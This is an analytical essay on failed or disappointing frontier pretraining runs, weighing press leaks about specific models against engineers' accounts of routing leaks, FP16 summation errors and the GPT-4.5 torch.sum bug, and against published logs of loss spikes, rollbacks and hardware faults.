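Google's own trouble explains part of that reversal. The company sells Gemini in a small, fast version called Flash and a larger one called Pro. In May 2026 it released Gemini 3.5 Flash and promised 3.5 Pro for June. *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*, by the Reuters reporters Sophia and Singh, describes the Pro model as built especially to catch up with rivals in coding and in agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself.

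June passed without a release. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* quotes Bloomberg's report that Google changed Gemini's training data late that month to improve its coding, "but the results were disappointing." *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) points out that this detail comes from a single source. Southern wrote on 16 July, so Google had at most about three weeks between changing the data and seeing the results. That is hardly enough time to pretrain a flagship model from scratch. Google more likely continued training an existing model or repeated the post-training. If so, the disappointing results came from an attempt to fix the model, and we still don't know what was wrong with the original run.

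Google repeatedly said in July that it would release Gemini 3.5 Pro. It was testing the model with partners and would ship it "as soon as it is ready", according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*. In the same announcement, Google said it had begun pretraining Gemini 4, which it called its "most ambitious training run". On 22 July Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, defended the company's AI strategy to investors, Sophia and Cai report in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*.

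The most informative leak came later, from the Wall Street Journal. According to Shao's account of it, Google discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash. Flash was improving so quickly that a Pro model that would have looked excellent in June could have been not worth releasing by September. On DeepSWE, a test in which a coding agent has to turn a short request into a working change to existing software, 3.5 Flash scored 37% and July's 3.6 Flash scored 49%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released at the start of September, scored about 74%, which matched Claude Opus 5 at an average cost of $2.36 per task instead of $11.84. Google reported the two lower Flash scores and independent testers reported the highest, so the comparison between them is approximate.

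Scaling laws don't account for the difficulty of improving a large model after pretraining. The Journal's sources said that changing a Flash model takes less computing capacity, so several teams can try different ideas at once, while each change to a Pro model uses more of a limited supply. A large model therefore improves more slowly after pretraining than a small one, and its lead can shrink while the developer is still working on it. Something similar may have happened to 3.5 Opus, which had to be worth its price next to an improved Sonnet, and to Orion, which was still in post-training when OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

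Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* (2026), a Bloomberg article, quotes Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, as saying that training a model of this kind can cost as much as $400 million, excluding researchers' pay. Singh was estimating from outside Google. That sum would buy about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s at $2.35 an hour and 40% utilisation, but Google uses its own chips, so this only indicates the scale. If Google reused the data, the code or the base model for Gemini 4, it lost less than the full amount.

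Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A company spokesperson said that Google no longer plans to release 3.5 Pro and that Argon is larger than the earlier Pro models (*Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, a Reuters report in The Business Times). Google responded to the failure of 3.5 Pro with a larger model, so it evidently didn't conclude that size had stopped helping.

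Opinions about Argon differ. Before the launch, some people with access to it told Bloomberg that it did well on benchmarks but struggled with certain coding tasks when employees used it. Two of them suspected that Google had focused on the tests rather than on ordinary usefulness. Google denied that the model was underperforming at coding, and an employee quoted in the same Business Standard article said there was wide agreement inside the company that it was among the best available. Google opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Pichai told Kantrowitz in an interview that month (*Sundar Pichai*) that users had put almost 25 trillion tokens through Argon in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as for Gemini 3, but that there were "pockets" of coding where it had to improve. His criticism was milder than that of the anonymous employees, but he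 too acknowledged a weakness in coding.

Gemini 3.5 Pro probably falls somewhere between doing its intended work poorly and doing it decently but not well enough to justify its price. There are no reports of a crash or an unexpectedly high loss, though the reports don't rule out a silent bug.

### What press reports can show

The main claims in these stories rest on very few people.

| Claim | Anonymous sources | Company's response | What followed |
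|---|---|---|---|
| Orion missed its target | Two | OpenAI declined to comment | Released as GPT-4.5, withdrawn from the developer service within months |
| 3.5 Opus gained too little for its size and cost | One | Anthropic declined to comment | Never released |
| Google's next Gemini was below expectations in late 2024 | Three | Google was "pleased with the progress" | Google released Gemini 2.0 that December |
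| Avocado was weaker than Gemini 3.0 | Two | Meta said its next model would be good | Muse Spark came out in April 2026 |
| New data did not fix 3.5 Pro's coding | One | Google said it would ship when ready | Google cancelled the release |

Later events support several of these claims. OpenAI did set a very high price for GPT-4.5 and soon withdrew it from developers, and Google did cancel 3.5 Pro. The leaks were at least good evidence that something was wrong. The number of articles adds little support, because 9to5Google and Southern were both repeating the same Bloomberg story, and the newsletter on Orion and its rivals was summarising other outlets. Ten articles may all rely on one employee, who may know only part of the project or may have lost an argument about it.

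Company statements have the opposite bias. They are reliable about prices, release dates and cancellations, which anyone can check, but much less reliable about reasons, because companies know that investors and customers will read them. Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* describes a lawsuit claiming that Pichai made 3.5 Pro seem on track while its training was going badly. The claim is unproven, but the lawsuit could bring out internal documents, which would be better evidence than anything published so far.

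Patel and colleagues dismiss the 2024 leaks as noisy and vague, and argue that spending is a better guide. Amazon, for example, was preparing 400,000 of its own chips for Anthropic, at a cost of about $6.5 billion including the data centres. Such spending shows that the people with access to the training results still believed in scaling. But those people can be wrong, and they might want the chips to serve customers or for RL, so the spending isn't evidence that any particular run went well.

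The reports are weakest on causes. Employees describe what a model does badly and sometimes offer an explanation, such as too little code, repetitive synthetic data or, at Google, bureaucracy and changing priorities. An outsider can't test these explanations without the loss curve and the forecast that the developer made before the run. Whether a run is disappointing also depends on that forecast, since a developer that expected too much will be disappointed by a sound run.

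None of these cases is a run that diverged or a working model that the developer withheld for safety. A later example of the second is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved in September 2026. Runs that diverge are missing because a company can restart or abandon them before anyone outside has heard of the model. Quiet successes are also missing, because journalists have little reason to write about a run that met its forecast, and a model used only to train other models may never become public.

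These stories are therefore not enough to calculate a failure rate. If Orion, 3.5 Opus, Behemoth, Avocado and 3.5 Pro all count as failures, which is a pessimistic reading, the rate is half if the four companies made 10 runs of comparable size in the period and a tenth if they made 50. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer. The stories also can't show whether failures are becoming more common, because the number of large runs and the number of reporters covering them have both grown.

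## Practitioners' accounts of bugs that spoil a run without stopping it

Engineers who have worked on large runs can explain causes that press reports leave vague, and two accounts are detailed enough to be useful. In May 2026, Dwarkesh Patel published notes on a conversation with an unnamed practitioner. A year earlier, OpenAI had released a recording in which three of its staff told Sam Altman how they had pretrained GPT-4.5. According to Patel's notes, the practitioner mainly blamed causal leaks, which expose later tokens to the model during training, and biased arithmetic, in which small errors all push the same way. A run with either fault can continue to the end.

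### How tokens reach the experts

The notes' examples of causal leaks come from mixture-of-experts models. In each mixture layer, the router gives every token a score for every expert. With T tokens and N experts, the scores form a table of T rows and N columns. A developer can use this table in two ways.

Token choice works along the rows, sending each token to the K experts with the highest scores for it, so a token's routing doesn't depend on any later token. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that without some balancing correction, routers usually send tokens to only a small subset of the experts, and the rest go untrained. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) adds that the overused experts become bottlenecks.

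In expert choice routing, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number, K × T/N. With 8,192 tokens (T), 64 experts (N) and an average of two experts per token (K), every expert takes exactly 256 tokens. Google introduced the method in 2022, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Meta Superintelligence* (Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025). A developer might want it for a very large run because it keeps all the chips equally busy.

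Token dropping is a compromise in which the router picks experts for each token, but each expert has a fixed capacity and drops the tokens that exceed it. If it drops the lowest-scoring tokens, a later token can displace an earlier one. Dropping the tokens that come latest in the text prevents this.

### How a later token affects an earlier one

Suppose a text reads either "the old bridge" or "the old man", and each word is one token. An expert has room for two of the tokens and takes those with the highest scores.

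| Token | Score | In "the old bridge" | In "the old man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9 | processed | processed |
| old | 0.6 | skipped | processed |
| bridge | 0.8 | processed | – |
| man | 0.3 | – | skipped |

At "old", the model has to predict the third word, which it should not have seen. But the expert has processed "old" only if the third word scores below 0.6. Later layers can detect whether the expert's output is there, and training will adjust them to use this clue because it lowers the loss. If the clue splits the likely next words into two equally probable groups, it provides one bit of information and cuts the loss on that token by ln 2, or about 0.69.

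When the finished model writes text, the third word doesn't exist yet. Only two tokens compete for two places, so the expert always processes "old". In training, the expert processed "old" only when a low-scoring word came next, so the model will tend to avoid words like "bridge" even where they fit best. The model then predicts the next word from text that includes these poor choices.

Patel wrote that he didn't fully understand why such a minor deviation was so harmful. His accompanying flashcards, *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, attribute the harm to the model learning to copy the answer, which leaves it with no useful training signal. That explanation describes a complete leak. With a partial leak, the model still has to predict whatever isn't revealed, so the harm should depend on how much the model relies on the leaked information.

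Even a tiny leak can mislead the developer, though. A leak of a hundredth of a bit per token lowers the loss by 0.007. A balanced run of 10^26 FLOP would need 1.6 times the compute to achieve the same reduction under the Chinchilla formula, or 1.9 times with the replication's constants. A team that compares designs by their loss could therefore mistake a leak for a valuable compute multiplier and adopt the design that contains it. Patel's source stressed that laboratories need a disciplined process for combining compute multipliers, because each can introduce a bug with a subtle bias.

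### How much can leak

The best evidence on expert choice comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University. They first calculated how much information the routing could carry. Each of the N experts selects KT/N of the T tokens, so one expert has "T choose KT/N" possible selections, and all the experts together have that number raised to the power N. Taking the base-2 logarithm and dividing by T gives the maximum in bits per token. For long texts, this maximum is greater than:

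K × log2((1 − R)/R), where R = K/N

With 16 experts and an average of two per token, R is 0.125 and the formula gives 2 × log2(7), or 5.6 bits per layer. Nine such layers could carry more than 50 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits, so the routing has enough capacity to reveal the next token. A model would use all of that capacity only if its routers encoded the coming text very efficiently, and nothing suggests that they do.

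Wang and colleagues then looked for a leak in practice. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the chunk, the group of tokens that compete for an expert's places. With chunks of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens they saw nothing odd. With chunks of 512, in which a token competes mostly with its near neighbours, the loss was abnormally low, by about 10%. When they shuffled the tokens before dividing them into chunks, so that the competitors mostly came from elsewhere, the drop went away. This control is convincing because shuffling leaves each expert with the same number of tokens and removes only the useful clue.

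Judging by the losses of similar models in the paper, a 10% drop in loss is about 0.3 bits per token. That is a tiny fraction of the theoretical 50 bits, but still suspiciously large. By the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute would lower the total loss of a model like GPT-4 by only about 2%. A careful engineer would therefore notice a sudden 10% gain, but could more easily mistake a leak a tenth that size for a real improvement.

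The paper calls such leaks fatal because they destroy a model's ability to generalise. However, its experiment measured the leaky model's loss but not the quality of its text. It therefore shows that a model will exploit an easy leak, but not how much worse the leak makes the model in use. Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

The practitioner who listed ten ways to fail at scaling thinks this problem gets worse with scale, because a small model often lacks the capacity to discover or exploit a subtle leak, while a large one can use it even if only a few bits leak. The practitioner's standard example is naive versions of expert choice. DeepSeek's experiment can't settle the question, because it varied how easy the leak was to use and kept the model the same size. Its results fit the claim, though, since a 2-billion-parameter model exploited the leak in short chunks but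 showed no sign of exploiting the harder one in long chunks, which a much bigger model might manage. If the practitioner is right, a faulty design would pass its derisking runs, and the developer would learn of the fault only in the expensive run.

### Balance without a leak

Developers can avoid this leak by keeping token choice and correcting the imbalance between experts. They usually do this by adding to the loss a penalty that grows when experts that already receive many tokens also get high scores from the router. The penalty has to be strong enough to balance the experts, but not so strong that it interferes with learning to predict text.

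Wang and colleagues instead give each expert a bias, a number that the program adds to the expert's scores only when choosing where tokens go. After every batch, the program lowers the bias of experts that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of the others, by the same small step. The program calculates these changes from past batches only. An engineer could easily reintroduce the leak by using the load of the current text, which would let later tokens influence earlier ones.

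In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than average with the penalty and 4% more with the bias. Loss was also 0.006 lower with the bias, both in this model and in one with 3 billion parameters. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) says the bias method first appeared in DeepSeek-V3, a large model released in December 2024. Since then, there has been less reason to risk using expert choice in a large run.

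### Errors that all point the same way

Computers round numbers after almost every operation, and most of the resulting errors are harmless because they cancel out. Suppose a program makes 10,000 rounding errors of 0.001 each. If their directions are random, the total error is typically about 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. If they all have the same direction, the total is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10. More operations widen this gap, because the total grows with the square root of the number of errors when their directions are random, but in proportion to that number when their directions are the same.

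Patel's example is a sum in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Ten of those bits record the digits after the leading 1, so the format has 1,024 evenly spaced values between 1 and 2, about 0.001 apart. It has as many values between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on, and the spacing therefore doubles from each range to the next. The spacing reaches 1 at 1,024 and 2 at 2,048.

Suppose a running total starts at zero and grows by 1 with each addition. It is exact up to 2,048. The next addition should give 2,049, which the format can't store. That number is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rounding rule rounds it down to 2,048. The same thing happens with every further addition, so after 10,000 additions the total is still 2,048, about a fifth of the correct value.

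The notes say that the total sticks at 1,024 and comes out ten times too small. This is a small mistake, because the format can store 1,025. The notes give the spacing between storable numbers as 0.001 from 1 to 2. That spacing doubles at each power of two, so it reaches 1 at 1,024 and 2 at 2,048, which is where the total actually sticks. The correction halves the error in the example but doesn't change the lesson.

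Large-scale training depends on sums like this. Each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how every parameter should change, and these values are called gradients. The chips then add up their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. If they keep the running total in FP16, it stops changing once it is 2,000 to 4,000 times as large as the next contribution. The sum loses most where many chips make small contributions in the same direction, which are the changes that the data consistently support. This unevenness matters because common optimizers such as Adam rescale each gradient by its typical size, so an equal reduction in all the gradients would do little harm.

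A test on fewer chips can miss the bug. If each of 1,000 chips contributes 1, the total is exactly right, but with 10,000 chips the same code loses four-fifths of the total. Real gradients vary, so some error would appear with fewer chips, but it would still grow with the number of chips. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on gives exactly 10,000, so a change in how the chips communicate could create the fault or hide it. Once someone has found the cause, the fix is simply to keep the running total in the usual 32-bit format, where it would stick only at about 16.8 million.

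Patel's source gave another example of bias: small numerical differences between the software that generates answers during RL and the software that trains the model on them.

### The rumours about Llama 4, Gemini 2 Pro and GPT-4

The notes link expert choice to Llama 4, token dropping to Gemini 2 Pro, and FP16 sums to the first attempt to train GPT-4. Anyone can check the FP16 sum by hand, and DeepSeek's experiment demonstrates the leak. The claims about particular models have much weaker support. Patel introduces the Llama 4 claim as a rumour and the other two with "apparently", and his flashcards describe all three as rumoured.

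Llama 4 is the only one of the three with a second account. In July 2025, ten months before the notes, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis named expert choice as one of four main causes of the failure of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but they explained the damage differently. During training, an expert might choose from about 128,000 tokens at once. When the model generates text, each conversation supplies one new token at a time, so the expert has very few to choose from. Models trained with expert choice therefore usually finish their training with token choice. According to their article, Meta made this switch partway through, and performance dropped so much that the model ended up clearly worse than one trained with token choice throughout.

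The article doesn't mention a leak, but its account is compatible with one. If Behemoth had come to rely on clues about later tokens, the switch would have removed them and performance would have dropped. The sudden change of routing could also have lowered performance without any leak. The two accounts may not be independent, since the rumour that reached Dwarkesh Patel could have started with the SemiAnalysis article.

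Meta's public descriptions of Llama 4 neither confirm nor rule out the rumour. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which collects them, says that Maverick sends each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others. PyTorch's *MetaShuffling*, a technical post on running the Llama 4 models, describes the routing in Scout and Maverick as "dropless token-choice". Both describe the released models in use, where one would expect token choice however Meta trained them, and neither covers Behemoth.

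The SemiAnalysis article lists three other causes, which are poor decisions more than bugs. Behemoth processed long texts in separate blocks, and in most layers the first token of a block couldn't draw on anything before it. SemiAnalysis argues that this harmed reasoning over long stretches of text, and that Meta lacked the tests to notice. Meta also switched during the run from public web data to pages it had collected itself, which it struggled to clean and deduplicate. Finally, the team added some design changes without testing them separately. SemiAnalysis presents the whole list as its own belief and names no source, but if the list is even roughly right, expert choice alone doesn't explain what went wrong.

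The notes contain only one sentence on Gemini 2 Pro, which doesn't explain how Google found the problem or what it did next. In the slightly more specific GPT-4 story, training was slow and went badly at first because of FP16 sums. GPT-4 was a great success in the end, so if the story is true, the bug wasted OpenAI's time and chips but didn't ruin the final model. The slip over 1,024 shows that a technical detail went wrong somewhere between the engineer and the published page, which is a reason for some caution about all of this testimony. None of the three stories establishes why a run failed, but they are better evidence of what people in the field find plausible.

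### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5 is much stronger evidence, because it comes from people who trained the model. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes with quotations from the recording, they said they almost always start a run with many unresolved problems and that a run without bugs is very unlikely.

The team had several open problems with different symptoms, including a crash that occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the crash would have been easy to dismiss. The engineers had tools to help distinguish hardware faults, corrupted data and errors in their own code, but the tools didn't identify the cause. They discussed the possible explanations and voted on the most likely one. The correct explanation, which had received the fewest votes, was a bug in torch.sum, a simple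 summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library that much of the field uses to build and train models.

OpenAI writes its own code for most of the heavy calculations and uses PyTorch's standard functions in a few minor cases. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted article about the recording, reports that the engineers first suspected their own, more complicated code. That was reasonable, since a basic function with so many users should have few bugs left. But the faulty part of torch.sum ran only under unusual conditions, when the data had particular patterns. Someone reading through the code noticed that OpenAI's run met those conditions, although most users' programs probably never did.

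Under those conditions, the function accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), another summary of the recording, matches Hamamoto's account on this point and explains how one bug could look like several. A program crashes if it tries to access a forbidden address, but if it reads a wrong address that is permitted, it keeps running with a wrong number. The engineers corrected the faulty line, and according to Deciphr AI's quotations, the other open bugs with seemingly distinct symptoms also disappeared.

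The crashes gave the engineers something to investigate. If the function had merely returned slightly wrong sums, they might not have looked. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a post by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, is therefore only partly right to describe the bug's effects as silent correctness failures. Tootoonchian's main point was that a team shouldn't tolerate a rare crash just because the run can restart after it.

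Engineers can also make the opposite mistake of treating several faults as one. OpenAI's *Core dump epidemiology* describes a series of strange crashes in the company's data systems, outside any training run. Every explanation had strong evidence against it, because the engineers were looking for one cause when there were two. One machine's processor was doing arithmetic incorrectly, and a widely used open-source library contained an 18-year-old bug. Engineers therefore can't reliably infer the number of faults from the number of symptoms, or from the age or popularity of the code.

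The GPT-4.5 account omits the most important figure for judging the run, which is how much damage the bug did. Accounts of the recording give neither the number of wrong sums nor the difference in loss before and after the fix. The staff did say that the scaling law had held for GPT-4.5, which would mean that the bug did little lasting damage, but they published no figures to support this, and OpenAI has an interest in saying so. Still, nothing in their account suggests that the torch.sum bug explains why the model disappointed people. The account is good evidence that such bugs occur in the largest runs and are hard to find, but weak evidence that they make the finished models much worse.

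The signs engineers watch for are also unreliable. One speaker compared judging a run's health to reading tea leaves, and the team said that things that looked very bad turned out to be fine about half the time. Stopping to investigate every odd curve would waste a lot of expensive time, but a laboratory would have missed the bug if it had ignored them.

Even the loss may be misleading. OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 partly by its loss on the company's internal code, which the model was not supposed to see in training. SemiAnalysis reports that during the run, OpenAI found that employees had copied parts of this code from public sources, which were in the training data. Some of the apparent progress was therefore memorisation. SemiAnalysis names no source for this. In the recording, made about three months before the article, OpenAI's staff still described the internal code as their best test. Both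 accounts could be true if OpenAI had removed the copied parts by then. Such a flaw doesn't damage the model, but it can persuade a developer that a disappointing run is going well.

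## Training logs: loss spikes, restarts and hardware faults

Some developers publish logs of the problems in a training run and how they responded, as Meta did in 2022 for OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. Over about two months of training on 992 chips, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and Meta's engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss diverged, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate.

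The same year, Google reported that the loss spiked about 20 times while it was training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. After each spike, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, which stopped the spike from recurring. The same batches caused no spike when the engineers fed them to the model from a different checkpoint, so the spikes apparently required a particular combination of data and parameters.

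By 2024, clusters had grown so large that hardware faults occurred every few hours. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because software handled nearly all the restarts.

### How to count spikes

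The most detailed recent logs come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) covers six newer models, ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest is the flagship, a mixture of experts with about 24 billion active parameters.

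Both reports measure how unusual the loss is at each step with a robust z-score:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a trailing window 1% as long as the whole run. MAD is the median distance between the loss and this moving median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. Medians are useful because one enormous spike hardly moves them, whereas it would inflate a mean and hide the next spike.

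A step counts as a spike if its z is above 5. In one example from the flagship, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times the usual fluctuation. The usual fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, so any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike. The test is sensitive, and most of the spikes it detects are harmless. Half of the spikes in the first part of the flagship's training lasted four steps or fewer.

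The team used a cruder rule to decide when to intervene. For the flagship, a program checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if ten steps in a row exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. *K2-V2* explains that width matters because wide spikes sometimes left the model worse at tasks, while narrow ones usually correct themselves and a restart uses compute.

### The flagship and the smaller models

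When the engineers intervened, they usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, which was at most 250 steps old. If that wasn't enough, they went back to an earlier checkpoint, which the team calls a rollback. The flagship model trained in two phases with different data, and the table shows each phase separately.

| Run | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per trillion tokens | Deepest rollback (steps) | Steps discarded, as a share of the final run |
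|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 3 | 0.6 | 6,005 | 1.1–3.0% |
| 3.7B | 1 | 0.05 | 453 | 0.04% |
| 7B | 43 | 2.0 | 22,124 | 3–86% |
| 32B | 13 | 0.6 | 2,747 | 0.5–3.2% |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 5 | 0.2 | 2,072 | 0.3–0.9% |
| 375B flagship, phase 1 | 29 | 4.1 | 4,217 | 5–58% |
| 375B flagship, phase 2 | 11 | 1.4 | 3,761 | 3–17% |

The last column is a calculation because *K2-Horizon* gives no total for discarded steps. It reports that 69% of the spikes in phase 1 and 35% of those in phase 2 happened on stretches of training that the team later discarded, but those stretches could be short. The number of rollbacks and the depth of the deepest one set limits on the total. In phase 1, the deepest of the 29 rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps and each of the others discarded more than 250, so the total was at least 11,217 steps and at most 122,293 (29 × 4,217), compared with the 210,000 steps that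 phase 1 contributed to the final model.

Across both phases, the number of steps discarded in rollbacks was between 4% and 36% of the number in the final run. The upper limit is unrealistic because it would require every rollback to be as deep as the deepest one. Ordinary restarts and the time chips spend reloading checkpoints add to the total.

The rollbacks lost little money. By the 6ND rule, the flagship's pretraining took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost around $3.5 million on H100s at $2.35 an hour and 40% utilisation. The rollbacks would then have cost between $0.1 million and $1.3 million. If they took the same share of a $163 million run, they would cost between $6 million and $59 million.

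The flagship's first phase was by far the least stable, but instability didn't increase with model size in the rest of the table. The 7B model needed 43 rollbacks and the 32B model 13, on the same collection of text. The 32B model used about twice as much compute as the flagship, because all its parameters are active for every token. One of the 7B model's rollbacks discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens, which is more text than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

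The table is poor evidence that instability grows with scale, because the flagship differed from most of the other models in more than size. It used larger batches and a different mix of data, and it lacked a change to the normalisation layers that the team credits with making training more stable. The 7B model had that change and was still unstable. With only one run for each model, nobody can separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

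In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of loss spikes came in the first 40% of training. The smallest K2-Horizon model had 91% of its spikes in that period, while the other runs had between 43% and 67%. If spikes were spread evenly, the share would be 40%. The team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference. It fell gradually in the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 run and the smallest K2-Horizon run, but stayed at its peak until the end of pretraining in the others. If that is right, a developer who keeps the learning rate high can expect spikes throughout the run, including near the end, when a failure puts the most work at risk.

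### Almost no warning

A developer could save much of this compute by predicting spikes. The obvious signal is the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the change indicated by the latest batch. The K2 team tested it on the flagship, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. Each standard deviation increase in the gradient norm in the ten steps before a spike was associated with an increase in the odds of a spike by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. The gradient norm 11 to 100 steps beforehand had no measurable predictive value. *K2-Horizon* notes that the late rise may already be part of the spike, so it gives little warning.

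Some loss spikes near the end of phase 1 were hard to get past. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the spot without spiking. New spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The engineers restarted the run more than 40 times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through.

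This fits what Google saw with PaLM. If the data alone had caused the first failure, going back further should not have helped, unless the order of the data changed. The model's state at step 199,500 probably made it vulnerable, and retraining from an earlier point gave it a slightly different state. The team deliberately set no limit on how often the monitoring program could restart from one checkpoint, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who could choose how far to go back.

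Other developers have avoided such trouble at similar scale. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens without any irrecoverable loss spikes or rollbacks. Moonshot AI reported no spikes for Kimi K2 (unrelated to the K2 models from Abu Dhabi) over 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's claim is weaker, since it allows for spikes that the run recovered from by itself. By the 6ND rule, each run took 3 × 10^24 FLOP or slightly more, about one and a half times the flagship's total, so frequent rollbacks are avoidable in training runs of this size.

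### Why bigger clusters fail more often

Hardware faults do grow with scale, for a simple reason. In the usual way of training, all the chips work on the same step and wait for one another, so one failed chip can stop the whole run. If faults are independent and each chip fails at the same average rate, the time between interruptions is:

time between interruptions = average time between faults for one chip ÷ number of chips

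Llama 3's training was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every 3.1 hours. With 16,384 chips, that is one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, or nearly six years of operation per chip, counting every fault as a chip fault, even those in cables and software. At the same rate per chip, a cluster ten times as large would be interrupted every 19 minutes on average, and its chance of running for an hour without an interruption would fall from 72% to 4%.

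How much compute this wastes depends on how quickly the run recovers. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and needs ten minutes to restart. An interruption then destroys five minutes of work on average and leaves the chips idle for another ten:

useful share of time = (time between interruptions − 5) ÷ (time between interruptions + 10), in minutes

For the Llama 3 cluster, this gives 92%, in line with what Meta reported. For the larger cluster, it gives 47%. To get back to 92%, the developer would have to save a checkpoint every minute and restart in one minute, or keep spare machines running and continue without the failed ones. Both are difficult engineering problems, but they don't involve the model, and the developer can work on them before the run starts.

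Hardware faults are only approximately independent. A failed switch or power supply can disable many chips at once, which causes fewer but larger interruptions. Fault rates also change over time, as engineers replace weak machines and new generations of chips bring new defects.

### Faults that never appear in the log

A chip can also produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed 6 of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to it, or one every nine days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster ten times as large would have one about every 22 hours. In its 2023 Gemini report, Google said it expected such events to affect training every week or two.

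One bad chip can affect the entire model, because the chips add their gradients together and all of them apply the sum. The harm depends on which bit is wrong. In a 32-bit number, an error in the last bit changes the value by about one part in ten million, which is negligible next to the noise in training. An error in the most significant bit of the exponent can change it by a factor of 10^38, and the loss then jumps or becomes NaN. A chip that keeps making errors between these extremes is the dangerous case. Engineers can find such a chip by repeating a calculation on different machines and comparing the answers, but that takes compute away from training.

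Meta's six cases are only the ones its engineers noticed, and all of these logs are likewise limited to faults that someone detected. The z-score compares the loss with its recent values, so it can't detect a fault that makes the model equally worse throughout training, as many silent software bugs would. Temporary damage can also occur without showing up in the loss. Partway through a later stage of training, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, fell by about 28 percentage points without a spike in the loss. The score recovered by the next test, and *K2-Horizon* gives no explanation.

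The logs also come mostly from runs well below the frontier. Training K2-V2 took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the 10^26 that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Training Llama 3 405B took nearly 4 × 10^25. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish nothing comparable for their recent models, so outsiders can't check whether their runs go more or less smoothly.

### Low utilisation as a hidden failure

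A run can also lose most of its compute without a spike or a crash, if its chips sit idle much of the time. In 2026, The Information reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, had around 500,000 Nvidia chips but a utilisation of only about 11%, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* puts Meta and Google at 40% or above. At 40%, about 138,000 chips would do the same work as xAI's 500,000. Compared with that level, xAI was losing 73% of its useful compute, far more than the upper limit for the K2-Horizon flagship's rollbacks.

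Tom's Hardware attributes the 11% to one site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, and blames its mix of chips. Citing a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, it lists roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. In synchronised training, the fast chips finish early and wait for the slow ones, an effect the article calls "exponential" at this scale.

Waiting for the H100s can't explain a drop in utilisation from 40% to 11%. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, and a GB200 chip is about two and a half times as fast. If every chip ran at the H100's speed, the cluster would do the work of 220,000 H100s instead of 250,000, a loss of 12%. Mixed chips may cause other problems, for example because software tuned for one type runs badly on another. The memo also covered xAI's whole fleet, which is more than twice the size of Colossus 1, so the utilisation of that site alone is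 still unknown.

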